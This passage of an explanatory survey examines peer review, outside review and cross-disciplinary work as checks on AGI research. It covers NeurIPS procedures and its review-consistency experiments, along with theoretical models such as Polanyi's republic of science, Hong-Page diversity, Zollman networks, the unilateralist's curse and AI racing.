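# Peer review, outside review and cross-disciplinary cooperation as governance of AGI research

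## What peer review, outside review and cross-disciplinary work mean in AGI research

Researchers working towards artificial general intelligence (AGI) check one another by reviewing papers for conferences and journals, bringing in colleagues from other disciplines and arguing in public. Some AI companies also let outsiders examine their models or safety practices. These practices are governance in a loose sense because they may influence what people build, publish or release, with or without legal backing. Their influence depends on who does the research, where the results appear and who can refuse to let the work go ahead.

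In peer review, other specialists assess a researcher's work, usually before a conference or journal accepts it. In outside review, people whom a company does not employ assess its models, evidence or safety practices. Cross-disciplinary work ranges from interdisciplinary teams, whose members have published in different fields, to looser arrangements, such as a psychologist criticising a computer scientist's test.

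### AGI and the "frontier"

AGI is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can do. More exact definitions differ. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has defined AGI by its ability to outperform humans "at most economically valuable work". In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) criticise this definition for reducing scientific and social questions to economic ones. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, require the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They split cognition into ten abilities, including reasoning, working memory and speed, weight them equally, and adapt tests that psychologists use on people. On that scale, they put GPT-5, a 2025 model since overtaken by newer ones, at 57%. They add that the score does not directly predict automation, so a system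 could in principle meet their definition but not OpenAI's.

Some researchers would drop the term "AGI". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way, so using humans as the standard for "general" intelligence is inconsistent from the start. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues criticize an "illusion of consensus" in which people who share the term assume they also share the goal. They also think the term's vagueness weakens the science, because no experiment can refute a claim that hasn't been clearly defined.

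Official documents mostly avoid this dispute. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research synthesis mandated by the governments that met at Bletchley Park in 2023, uses "general-purpose AI" for models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, and discusses risks that arise at its "frontier". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, also uses the term "general-purpose AI". "Frontier AI" then means general-purpose AI at or near the state of the art, as it does in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026). The term is useful because it refers to models that people can test today, and nobody has to settle whether AGI is near, or even possible, before writing a rule.

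The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) defines frontier AI by capability, with no fixed threshold for computing power, so the boundary moves with the technology. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, known as SB 53, sets a fixed threshold. According to a summary by the law firm Orrick, *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the act covers general, adaptable models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. Officials can check a fixed threshold, but it becomes outdated as the technology advances. A capability definition avoids this problem but requires someone to judge who meets it. Under either approach, frontier AI companies are those that train the most capable general-purpose models, and they include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

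### One paper at a conference

A university group that has found a cheaper way to train a model might send its paper to NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. NeurIPS's *Main Track Handbook* (2026) requires the authors to upload an anonymous PDF with at most nine pages of main text, plus a checklist on reproducibility, research ethics and effects on society. They may already have posted the same work under their own names as a preprint, a paper that authors make public before, or without, peer review, but reviewers must not search for it.

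Reviewers bid for the papers they want to review. The conference does not assign a paper to anyone who has shared an employer or written research with its authors in the last three years. A paper usually gets three to five scores, according to *Rejoinder* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which discusses conference review as a statistical problem. At NeurIPS, each reviewer rates quality, clarity, significance and originality from 1 to 4, gives an overall score from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), and rates their own confidence from 1 to 5. A confidence score of 3 means the reviewer did not carefully check the mathematics or other details. Reviewers also don't have to read the supplementary material. Acceptance therefore means that several specialists found the work sound and worth presenting, but it does not certify that every step is right.

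The 2026 timetable appears in NeurIPS's *Evaluations & Datasets 2026 Reviewing Guidelines* (2026), which cover a track that runs on the same dates. Reviewing opened on 29 May, and authors saw their reviews on 22 July. NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026) describes a new addition to the reviews, an initial summary, or meta-review, by the area chair, the senior reviewer who oversees the paper. It lists the most important objections so that authors can focus their reply on them. Authors had five days to reply, with up to 10,000 characters per review, and could not submit a revised paper. Authors, reviewers and the area chair then discussed the paper for a week, followed by another week of discussion that the authors could not see.

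The area chair then writes a final meta-review, recommends acceptance or rejection, and goes over the decision with a senior area chair, who discusses it with the program chairs in charge of the whole process. NeurIPS tells its area chairs that their judgement "largely determines our program". Area chairs can overrule even unanimous reviewers, provided their justification is as thorough as a full review. Authors learned the result on 24 September, almost four months after reviewing began.

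A reviewer who suspects serious harm can flag the paper for a separate review by people with expertise in ethics. These ethics reviewers can only comment, but in extreme cases the program chairs can reject a paper whatever its scientific merit. Journals differ from conferences mainly in that they take submissions all year and often ask for several rounds of revision. If a conference or journal rejects a paper, the preprint stays online and the authors can submit the paper elsewhere.

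### A report from a company

When a frontier AI company develops a new model, its own staff train it, test it and write up the results in a technical report or a model card (a document covering details such as the model's purpose, training data, test scores and safety features). Company lawyers and press officers may go through the draft. The company then puts it online, often on the day it releases the model. No area chair picks reviewers, and no outsider can hold the document back until its authors have addressed an objection. Su and colleagues observe that much of the research from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek comes out as reports that "cannot wait for the peer review process".

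Readers can criticise such a report afterwards, but they often cannot repeat the work. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, finds that developers released 80 of 95 notable models in 2025 without their training code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the amount of training data or the training time for several of their most resource-intensive systems. NeurIPS asks its authors for enough information to reproduce their results, but no such rule applies to a company that publishes on its own website.

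Unreviewed work can still be influential. In 2023 researchers at Microsoft, an investor in OpenAI, posted a preprint that reported "sparks" of AGI in OpenAI's model GPT-4. By January 2024 it had 1,183 citations, according to *Preprinting in AI Ethics*, an article in the magazine *Communications of the ACM*.

### Who does the research, and why much of it skips the journals

Companies build nearly all the leading models. Of the 95 notable models that Stanford HAI lists for 2025, 87 came from industry, one from academia, five from collaborations between industry and universities, and two from elsewhere. OpenAI alone produced 19. The list is not exhaustive, because the research group Epoch AI selects the models by hand for technical advance, historical significance or citations. Its emphasis on state-of-the-art systems also favours developers that can afford to build them.

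Cost pushed universities out of training frontier models. Less than a decade ago, an academic could train a language model on a handful of graphics processors, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI, according to *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a journalistic account of the field in Transformer. Training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 of these chips and hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of computing. Universities still offer freedom to choose a subject, a steady supply of students, and nearby departments of law, psychology and philosophy. Safety nonprofits such as Apollo Research and Redwood Research try to combine some of that freedom with a faster pace. US federal agencies have shown limited interest in funding research on aligning AI with human values, so most such nonprofits depend on donors who worry about the risks of advanced AI. Many of these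 donors have ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that looks for causes where money does the most good.

Speed is the most common reason for bypassing journals. A journal may take more than four months, while companies release new models several times a year. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that people who expect AGI within two years may feel they have no time to write papers at all.

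Review also depends on access, because a reviewer who cannot run a model or see how it was trained can do little to check what its makers write about it. Outsiders cannot look inside the most capable closed models, and David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, says many researchers feel they must join a company to study the state of the art. That may be less true than they think, since some company employees report having little more access than academics do.

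Competition also affects what gets published and when. Bengio and colleagues note that developers have incentives to keep important information proprietary, and since about 2022 OpenAI and DeepMind have tightened control over what their staff may publish. Among academics, rivalry tends to speed up publication because a dated preprint establishes who had the idea first.

Computer scientists routinely post preprints, while social scientists and philosophers do so less often, so a mixed team has to decide whose custom to follow. *Preprinting in AI Ethics* points to another difficulty: few high-ranking outlets have specialists who can review research on the ethics of AI.

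### What a check can reach

A check on research can affect publication, belief, funding or release, and different people control each of them. Editors and program chairs decide what enters a journal or conference, though authors can post a preprint without their approval. Readers, including other researchers, officials and the public, decide what to believe. Agencies, donors and investors decide what to fund. The company that owns a trained model decides whether to release it for others to use, within whatever law applies, and can train a model without ever releasing it.

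Peer review has the most power over publication. Program chairs at NeurIPS can reject a paper, and for plagiarism or collusion they can also reject the offender's other submissions and inform their employer. Acceptance influences belief somewhat, because readers take it as a mark of quality, and it helps academics win grants and jobs. But a journal cannot stop a training run, the weeks or months of computing that produce a model, because companies don't rely on editors for the chips, electricity and engineers they need. The International Conference on Machine Learning accepted a paper by Blili-Hamelin and colleagues that argued against AGI as a goal, but no company had to change its goal as a result.

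Cooperation between disciplines affects research earlier than review does, by shaping the questions researchers ask and the measures they use. Kevin McGrew of the Institute for Applied Psychometrics co-wrote the paper that proposed the ten-part AGI score, which is based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists developed from about a century of test results. Using ideas from another field can change what people believe about a model. It can also give a score more authority than it deserves, because psychologists disagree about what intelligence is, as Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out. A funder can make a mixed team a condition of a grant. Without such a condition, a partner from another field can do little more than try to persuade colleagues or take their own name off the paper.

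Open debate can change what people believe, sometimes quickly. When a group announced a room-temperature superconductor in a 2023 preprint, other researchers tried to replicate it and seem to have debunked it within a couple of weeks. Most preprints don't get that much attention. Nobody can enforce the outcome of a debate, but lawmakers can draw on it when they write laws. In the findings of SB 53, the California legislature cites the California Report on Frontier AI Policy and testimony from its own hearings (ETO AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

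Outside review comes closest to release, because the reviewer may see the model, or the company's argument that it is safe, before the public does. The company controls that access, including whether reviewers can work in its offices, and usually decides what to do about the findings. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated frameworks in 2025 for managing the risks of more capable models, and that most such measures remain voluntary. Voluntary checks can still change a release. Several companies chose to add safeguards to new models that year because testers could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

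A legislature can make some of this mandatory. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* says the act requires developers to publish their governance frameworks and transparency reports, creates a channel for reporting critical safety incidents, and extends whistleblower protections. California's Attorney General can seek civil penalties from developers that do not comply, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). The act does not prevent a developer that meets these duties from training and releasing the model it wants.

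## Theoretical arguments for and against letting researchers govern themselves

Because the law leaves developers so much freedom, much depends on how well researchers check themselves and one another. *The Republic of Science* (Polanyi, 1962) makes the classic argument that researchers need no supervisor. Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist turned philosopher, was answering British scientists who wanted the state to steer research towards the public good.

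### Polanyi's republic of science

Polanyi imagines a group of helpers who must finish a very large jigsaw puzzle quickly. If they share out the pieces and work separately, few of the pieces in any one pile will fit together. If they work in sight of one another, each can watch for the gaps that the latest piece has opened and fill those they are best placed to fill, without anyone planning the whole. A supervisor who gave all the orders would limit the group to what one person can see. Polanyi argues that scientists coordinate in the same way, each choosing the next problem in light of what others have published.

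Someone also has to keep bad work out of science, but no scientist understands more than a tiny part of it. Polanyi argues that overlapping expertise solves this problem. A chemist may be unable to judge astronomy but can judge some physics, and some physicists can judge astronomy. Chains of such overlaps connect every field and hold them all to similar standards. Polanyi describes this kind of authority as "established between scientists, not above them". Referees and appointment committees judge work by its plausibility, scientific value and originality. The first two standards favour conformity, while originality favours dissent.

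Scientists also continue to scrutinize one another's work after publication. In 1947 the Royal Society published experiments by Lord Rayleigh that, if correct, would have been more revolutionary than the discovery of nuclear fission. The physicists Polanyi asked could find no fault in them, but none believed the results or thought the experiments worth repeating. Polanyi thinks they missed nothing by ignoring the experiments.

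Polanyi supports his claim that planning fails with an episode from 1945, when a government committee asked the Royal Society to list neglected subjects that deserved more support. Polanyi helped to write the chemistry list and found it vague and trivial. Its call for a strong school of analytic chemistry never reached him at Manchester, where he was professor of physical chemistry. The episode is thin evidence because the list came with no money or powers, and it doesn't show what a funder with both could have done.

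Polanyi's argument depends on scientists seeing one another's results, and much frontier AI research does not meet that condition. A company's researchers can read the open literature while their employer keeps its own methods secret. They benefit from other scientists' work, but those scientists cannot build on the company's hidden work or find errors in it. Polanyi wrote that he had "merely set aside" the work of industrial and government laboratories, so he did not claim to cover this case. Fehér, a commentator on Polanyi, describes a sharp split in his thought between pure science, which seeks truth for its own sake, and applied science, which seeks useful knowledge. Training a frontier model is hard to classify as either.

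Rivalry is less of a problem than secrecy, at least among academics, who race to publish first. Rivals are often the people most able and most eager to find mistakes. But a reviewer may also gain from delaying a competitor's paper, and rival companies have more to gain from secrecy. The mutual checking that Polanyi described between scientists in neighbouring fields lasts only as long as they are rewarded for work that others can see.

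The neighbours also judge only scientific merit, in the form of plausibility, value and originality, and not harm. Polanyi recalls a BBC programme in January 1945 on which he and Bertrand Russell were asked about technical uses of relativity. Neither could think of one, though the first atomic bomb exploded a few months later. Polanyi takes this as proof that nobody can steer science towards useful ends, but it is equally good evidence that excellent scientists may not see a danger coming from their own field or the one next door. *Michael Polanyi on Freedom of Science* (Hartl, 2012) recommends taking Polanyi's warnings about economic influence on science seriously while moderating his main conclusions, which seems right for AI. Polanyi's mechanism explains well how open research corrects its errors, but it gives no reason to expect closed research to do the same, or to expect open research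 to hold back when it should.

### Do diverse groups beat expert ones?

Neighbouring researchers with the same training may also share blind spots, and then a mistake can pass along the whole chain. This is one reason to want reviewers and research teams from several disciplines, though measuring how separate the disciplines around AI are requires publication data. Hong and Page (2004) make the best-known formal argument for mixed groups in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*.

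Their main evidence is a computer simulation that places 2,000 possible solutions on a circle and gives each a random value between 0 and 100. A "problem solver" is a search procedure with three different step lengths between 1 and 12, such as 1, 4 and 11. It tries each step in turn, moves whenever it finds a higher value, and stops when none of the three steps leads to an improvement. There are 1,320 such procedures. In a group, each member starts where the last one got stuck, and the group stops only when every member is stuck at the same point.

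Hong and Page compared a group of the ten procedures that scored best on their own with a group of ten drawn at random. Over 50 trials, the best ten averaged 92.56 together and the random ten 94.53. The best procedures tend to resemble one another and get stuck in the same places, whereas the random ones differ enough that one can make progress where another is stuck. Choosing at random also sacrificed very little ability, since in one typical run the best of all the procedures scored 87.3 alone and the worst 84.3. A review panel drawn at random from the public would sacrifice much more.

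Hong and Page also prove a theorem, which needs these assumptions:

- no solver ever makes a solution worse;
- no solver finds the best solution from every starting point;
- wherever one solver is stuck short of the best solution, some other solver can improve on it;
- one solver is better on average than all the others.

*Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) gives a small example in which two different solvers outperform two copies of the better one. Four solutions, a, b, c and d, are worth 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 and 1. The first solver can move from a to b and from c to d, but is stuck at b. The second can only move from b to c. Averaged over the four starting points, the first scores 0.75 and the second about 0.69. Two copies of the first solver still score 0.75, because both are stuck at b. The first and second together always reach d, because the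 second can move from b to c and the first can then move from c to d.

In 2014 the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* that the theorem is false as stated and trivial once corrected. The correction is to require that no two solutions have the same value. Otherwise a solver can move to an equally good solution, and the group may never improve. To show that the corrected theorem is trivial, Thompson uses a die whose six faces stand for six solvers, with number 1 the best. If the die is thrown 50 times, the resulting group of 50 will almost certainly include all six solvers. If it is thrown 10,000 times and only the best 50 results are kept, all 50 will almost certainly be number 1. By assumption, all six solvers together always find the best solution and number 1 alone does not, so the first group wins. The theorem in effect compares everyone with one person,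 because it allows thousands of copies of each solver, unlike real hiring.

That objection does not undermine the simulation, whose result Thompson reproduced. Thompson attributed the result to randomness, because groups chosen to be as diverse as possible, by Hong and Page's own measure, did worse than the median random group. Singer, in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019), defends the original reading and concludes that researchers need a clearer measure of diversity. Daniel Kuehn, in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* (2017), rejects Thompson's mathematical criticisms but values the discussion of randomness. Grim, Singer and colleagues ran the most useful test in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019). They chose members non-randomly so that each group covered as many different step lengths as possible. These groups clearly beat the random ones,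 so the benefit comes from having members who try different things.

Grim and his co-authors also found conditions under which the effect disappears. In the original simulation, neighbouring solutions have unrelated values, so a procedure that does well on one problem succeeds through luck rather than expertise and will not do well on the next. When Grim's team made the values change more gradually around the circle, some procedures did well on problem after problem, and past a certain smoothness the best performers narrowly beat the random group (0.760 against 0.756 in one setting). Allowing longer steps, which gave the solvers more methods to choose from, put the random groups ahead again.

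So a mixed panel should help most with questions that nobody has a reliable method for answering yet, and AGI research has plenty of these. But these models leave out most of what makes mixed groups difficult. Every solver ranks the solutions the same way, whereas people who study AGI disagree about what would count as a good outcome. Every solver also recognises an improvement as soon as a colleague proposes it, but a philosopher may not recognise one in a machine-learning proof. Hong and Page themselves warn that groups with diverse identities often have more conflict and less trust. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* replicates the simulations and concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models give no reliable evidence of when it does.

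### How much should researchers tell one another?

*The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman, 2007) gives a case in which more communication does harm, whereas Polanyi's jigsaw analogy suggests that more is always better. Four medical researchers are choosing between an old treatment, which they understand well, and a new one. They put the probability that the new one is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Each works on the treatment they think is better, so only the last two test the new one.

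Suppose the new treatment is better, but both tests go slightly against it. Each result has a probability of 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse. When all four researchers share the results, Bayes's rule (the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence) lowers their estimates of the probability that the new treatment is better to about 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. All four estimates are now below one half, so everyone returns to the old treatment. Work on the old treatment provides no information about the new one, so the group never discovers its mistake. The chance of two such results is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only their own result, their estimate would have been about 0.56, and they would have run another test.

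Zollman then simulated larger groups in three arrangements: a ring in which each researcher hears only from two neighbours, a ring with one extra member connected to everybody, and a group in which everybody hears from everybody. The fully connected group settled on an answer fastest but was wrong most often, while the simple ring was slowest and most reliable. Less connected groups keep a minority view alive long enough for more evidence to come in. A later paper, *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (Zollman, 2009), adds that stubbornness can have the same effect as limited information, but that researchers who are both stubborn and poorly informed may never agree.

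Zollman's result holds only under narrow conditions. He gave the old treatment a success rate of 0.5 and the new one 0.501, and believed that changing these numbers would not alter the ranking of the three arrangements. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) tested this by running each setting at least 10,000 times. It varied the better success rate from 0.501 to 0.7, the number of trials per round from 1 to 6,000, and the size of the group from 4 to 100. The ring did better only when there were few researchers, small batches of data and hardly any difference between the options. Otherwise all the arrangements tended to find the truth, and the ring just took longer.

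Some frontier research does resemble that narrow case. Only a few companies can afford the largest training runs, each can do only a few, and the difference between two methods may be slight. But this does not justify company secrecy. In Zollman's ring everyone still reports honestly to two neighbours, so a good result eventually reaches everyone. The model does not cover a company that reports to nobody. Rosenstock and colleagues also treat such models as showing what might happen in a real community, which needs further study before anyone acts on it. Both versions leave out fraud, money and the possibility that a wrong choice harms someone outside the group.

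### Should review come before publication?

The researchers in Zollman's model publish all their results, favorable or not, without asking permission. Heesen and Bright (2021), in *Is Peer Review a Good Idea?*, think real scientists should do the same. Under their proposal, authors publish a paper by posting it in an open online archive when they judge it ready. Other researchers comment, and the authors post new versions. Journals remain as curated collections of papers, chosen through review after publication.

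Heesen and Bright judge the two systems by how much knowledge scientists produce and how quickly. Review before publication takes time that reviewers and editors could spend on research. It also delays results, and others may duplicate the work in the meantime. It gives a few editors a large say in people's careers, too. They would rather rely on what they call long-run credit, meaning the citations, prizes and follow-up work that a paper earns from the whole field.

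Heesen and Bright find little benefit in peer review. If reviewers could recognise quality, two reviewers of the same paper should tend to agree, yet at one leading medical journal they agreed barely more often than chance. Machine-learning conferences have since measured the same kind of noise in controlled experiments. Reviewers also seldom catch fraud, because they read the paper without repeating the work. Heesen and Bright grant that low agreement might mean only that reviewers care about different virtues, but reply that readers would then have little reason to trust a judgment based on whichever virtues two or three strangers happened to value.

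Heesen and Bright acknowledge two difficulties with their proposal. Journalists and officials use peer review as a stamp of approval, and nobody knows what they would use instead. Also, without journals to draw attention to unknown authors, readers might turn even more to famous ones. Heesen and Bright count both points as neutral because evidence is lacking, and conclude that their proposal is better in some respects and worse in none. This step is weaker than the rest of their argument, because either effect could turn out to be large even though nobody has measured it. They do say that their conclusion is only about present evidence and remains quite uncertain.

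*Peer review may not be such a bad idea* (2022), a reply to Heesen and Bright in the same journal, argues that they ignore the burden of changing systems, overlook ways in which review before publication helps to avoid bias, and do not consider the drawbacks of having many more papers in circulation. The objection about bias has some force in AI, because a reader who first sees a paper online under a famous laboratory's name lacks the protection of anonymous review. The objection about the number of papers matters more as AI makes them easier to write.

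AI research, with its preprints, already resembles the proposal in part. What it lacks is an agreed stamp that comes later.

Another reason to keep some review before publication is that nobody can recall a dangerous result once it is out. Heesen and Bright's standard does not cover this. Readers can correct a false result later, but if a paper explains how to make a pathogen more infectious or how to strip the safeguards from a model, a check helps only if it comes before publication. This is an argument for screening a small class of papers for danger, not for making every author wait for three opinions on novelty.

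### When one group can act for everyone

Even careful screening fails if authors can publish elsewhere. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg analysed this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016). In one of their examples, scientists accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think publishing the discovery is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and it soon becomes widely known.

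Even unselfish scientists will each make some error when estimating whether publication would do more good than harm. If any one of them can publish alone, the most optimistic scientist makes the decision, and that person is likely to be too optimistic.

Suppose five groups could each release something harmful, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all five hold back is 0.9^5, or about 59%, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 41%. With ten groups, it is about 65%. To reduce the risk for five groups to 10%, each would have to cut its own error rate to about 2%.

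Requiring agreement is the obvious remedy, though it can block good projects. The table uses the same five groups and gives each a 10% chance of rejecting a good project and the same chance of approving a bad one.

| Rule | A harmful project goes ahead | A beneficial project goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Any one group may act | 41% | 99.999% |
| A majority must agree | 0.9% | 99.1% |
| All five must agree | 0.001% | 59% |

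When every group has a veto, the unilateralist's curse works in reverse and the most pessimistic group decides. Majority rule works well against both problems. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg propose a principle of conformity, under which people in this position should give some weight to what the others would decide, even when they are sure of their own view. They can do so by talking first, by voting, or by holding back when they notice that others with the same opportunity have not taken it.

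The case for diverse groups, where a single unusual member can save everybody, is compatible with the unilateralist's curse because the two models treat bad ideas differently. Hong and Page's solvers see the true value of every proposal and never accept one that makes things worse, so an odd suggestion does no harm. In the unilateralist's curse, a bad idea takes effect before anyone else can reject it. Researchers can therefore welcome unusual opinions in discussion and still want a joint decision on anything they cannot undo.

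The 41% figure holds only if the errors are independent. AI companies hire from the same universities and their researchers read the same papers, so their errors probably overlap. If their errors overlapped completely, the chance would fall to 10%, but a majority vote would no longer help, since all five would be wrong together. The model also assumes that everyone wants the common good and that a release is final. A company that profits from a release may go ahead even if it judges the dangers correctly. Holding back may also achieve little if others can soon catch up, a problem OpenAI faced when it released the language model GPT-2 in stages in 2019.

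### Racing with and without knowledge of rivals

*Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, drops the assumption of shared goals. In its model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of precaution, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

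Suppose two teams with e = 1 know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by 0.4. If the leader takes full precautions, the follower can win by cutting its own to just under 0.6. It will do so, because this gives it nearly a 60% chance of a safe victory, while losing is worth nothing to it. The leader foresees this and lowers its own precautions to 0.4, the size of its lead, so that the follower could not win even with no precautions. The chance of disaster is then 60%, and it would be higher if the lead were smaller.

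Suppose that capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 2 and that neither team knows even its own. A team that cuts its precautions by a small amount raises its chance of winning by half that amount. But in the half of cases it would have won anyway, its AI is less safe by the full amount of the cut. The gain and the loss cancel out, and larger cuts leave the team worse off, so both teams take full precautions and the chance of disaster is zero. If each team knows its own capability but not its rival's, the chance of disaster is one in three. If each team knows both capabilities, it is about 42%.

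In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, information can make the race more dangerous because teams can use it to work out how much safety they must give up to win. But it can also reduce the danger. With capabilities between 0 and 1 and enmity of one half, the danger is about 56% when teams know only their own capability and 42% when they know everything. The result is therefore a warning that openness about progress can do harm, not a general law that it does.

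The number of teams and their hostility also matter. With five teams that know nothing, capabilities between 0 and 2 and full enmity, precautions fall from 1 to 0.4. If enmity falls to 0.4, precautions return to 1. In this model, joint research and friendly contact between laboratories could reduce the danger even if they produced no new safety technique, because each team would mind less if another won.

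The model contains one race, one prize and one kind of disaster, and every team knows exactly how much risk it is taking. Real companies release a series of products and can lose customers over an unsafe one. They can also negotiate, and governments can set a minimum level of precaution for all of them. Some safety work makes a product more useful, so it doesn't slow development. Each of these omissions makes the model too pessimistic. But the model also leaves out overconfidence, and a team that overestimates its precautions will take more risk than it intended.

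### What to be open about

If knowing about rivals can be dangerous but secrecy stops other researchers from finding mistakes, then a recommendation for "more openness" should specify what is to be open. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) distinguishes openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals.

Bostrom expects most forms of openness to do good in the short term, because more people can use and improve what already exists. Later, when someone is close to very powerful AI, openness about code and science, and possibly about capabilities, can remove the time needed for safety. Suppose the leading project is six months ahead and a safety method would delay it by three months. It can use the method and still finish first. But if everyone has published their code and methods, the lead may have shrunk to a few weeks,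 and a project that stops for three months will lose to one that doesn't.

On the other hand, openness makes it less likely that one company or government will control all of the technology, and it lets outsiders contribute to safety. It probably also speeds up progress. Bostrom points out that the value of speed depends on whose interests count. People alive now may gain a lot from getting AI's benefits sooner, while for future generations a few years matter much less than whether the transition goes well.

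Bostrom's analysis has no equations and does not weight these considerations, so it cannot settle how much a company should publish. It also assumes that the leading developer would use its lead to work on safety, which a company under pressure from investors might not do. Its firmest conclusion is that openness about safety techniques and goals is probably good in both the short and long term.

It is hard to publish evidence of a model's safety without also revealing its capabilities. A company that wants to convince outsiders that its safeguards are strong enough has to give them some idea of what the model could do without those safeguards, and rivals can read this too. The company could instead show the evidence to a few reviewers who promise to keep it confidential. The public must then trust those reviewers, and the wider network of scientists in neighbouring fields that Polanyi described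 cannot check their work.

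## Controlled experiments on conference peer review

Heesen and Bright argued against review before publication partly on the grounds that two reviewers of the same paper seldom agree. A conference can measure this agreement by sending the same papers to two committees that work separately, as NeurIPS did in 2014 and 2021. Other machine-learning conferences have changed one step of the review process for a random selection of papers or reviewers and compared them with the rest.

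### Two committees for the same paper

In 2014 the program chairs of NeurIPS, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, chose about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions at random to be reviewed by two independent committees. They divided the reviewers between the committees at random and the area chairs by hand, so that both committees covered the necessary subjects. A paper got into the conference if either committee accepted it. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports the results for the 166 papers that completed the process. Both committees accepted 22 papers, both rejected 101, and they disagreed about the other 43 (25.9%). Cortes had predicted 25% disagreement and Lawrence 20%, while the median forecast on a public prediction site was about 30%.

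By 2021 NeurIPS received more than five times as many papers, and many researchers complained that growth had made its decisions more erratic. That year's program chairs repeated the experiment to check whether this was true. As Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) explain in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, they copied a random tenth of the submissions, gave each of these papers two area chairs and twice the usual number of reviewers, and divided these people at random between the two copies. The committees did not know about the experiment. Submitting authors learned of it just before they saw their reviews, and the chairs asked them to answer each set independently.

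When the reviews went out, 882 of the copied papers were still under consideration. Authors later withdrew 118 of them. The committees' recommendations on the other 764 were as follows.

| | Committee B accepts | Committee B rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Committee A accepts | 99 | 107 |
| Committee A rejects | 96 | 462 |

The committees disagreed about 203 (107 + 96) of the 882 papers, or 23.0%. Committee A accepted 206 papers and committee B accepted 195, so the overall acceptance rate was 401 out of 1,764 decisions, or 22.7%. If both committees had accepted papers at random at that rate, the expected disagreement rate would have been 2 × 0.227 × 0.773 = 35.1%, where the 2 counts both ways to disagree (A accepts and B rejects, or the reverse). The actual rate was about a third lower.

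Authors care more about how many accepted papers would have failed with different reviewers. Each of the 203 disagreements includes one acceptance that the other committee did not share, so this happened for 203 of the 401 acceptances, or 50.6%. With random decisions it would be 77.3%. The 50.6% figure is much higher than the 23.0% disagreement rate because the committees agreed mostly on what to reject. Only 203 of the 1,363 rejections and withdrawals (14.9%) were for papers that the other committee accepted.

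In 2014 the other committee rejected 43 of 87 accepted papers, or 49%, so there is no sign in the experiments that growth made decisions noisier. The experiments couldn't have detected a moderate change, though. Cortes and Lawrence estimate from their small sample that between 38% and 62% of accepted papers would have been accepted again.

Some of the disagreement in 2021 was mild. Area chairs could mark a decision as one that might go the other way, and counting such cases as agreement lowers the disagreement rate from 23.0% to 16.0%. But all 118 withdrawn papers are counted as agreed rejections in the 23.0% figure, and excluding them raises it to 26.6% (203/764).

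The program chairs also showed the area chairs and senior area chairs of disputed papers what the other committee had written. In 48% of the responses, these chairs called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In 45% they stood by their own committee, and in 7% they thought the other committee was right. But in some cases one committee had found an incorrect proof, a flawed method or very similar earlier work that the other had missed. The responses covered 99 of the 203 disputed papers, and both committees responded for only 18, so it is unclear how common such oversights were.

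The authors' behaviour may also have affected the results. Some wrote a detailed reply only for the copy with the better scores, and for 50 papers they commented only on that copy. This may explain why the committees accepted 22.7% of the copied papers, compared with 25.8% of papers outside the experiment.

Running a second committee in the 2021 experiment added about 10% to the program committee's workload. To measure disagreement with less work, *The Review Lottery* (2026) simulates pairs of committees using public reviews from another large conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), from 2017 to 2025. In the setting closest to NeurIPS practice, its simulated disagreement for 2021 matches the 23.0% that NeurIPS measured. If the match holds in other years, conferences could track noise annually without reviewing any papers twice.

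### Why stricter selection was more arbitrary

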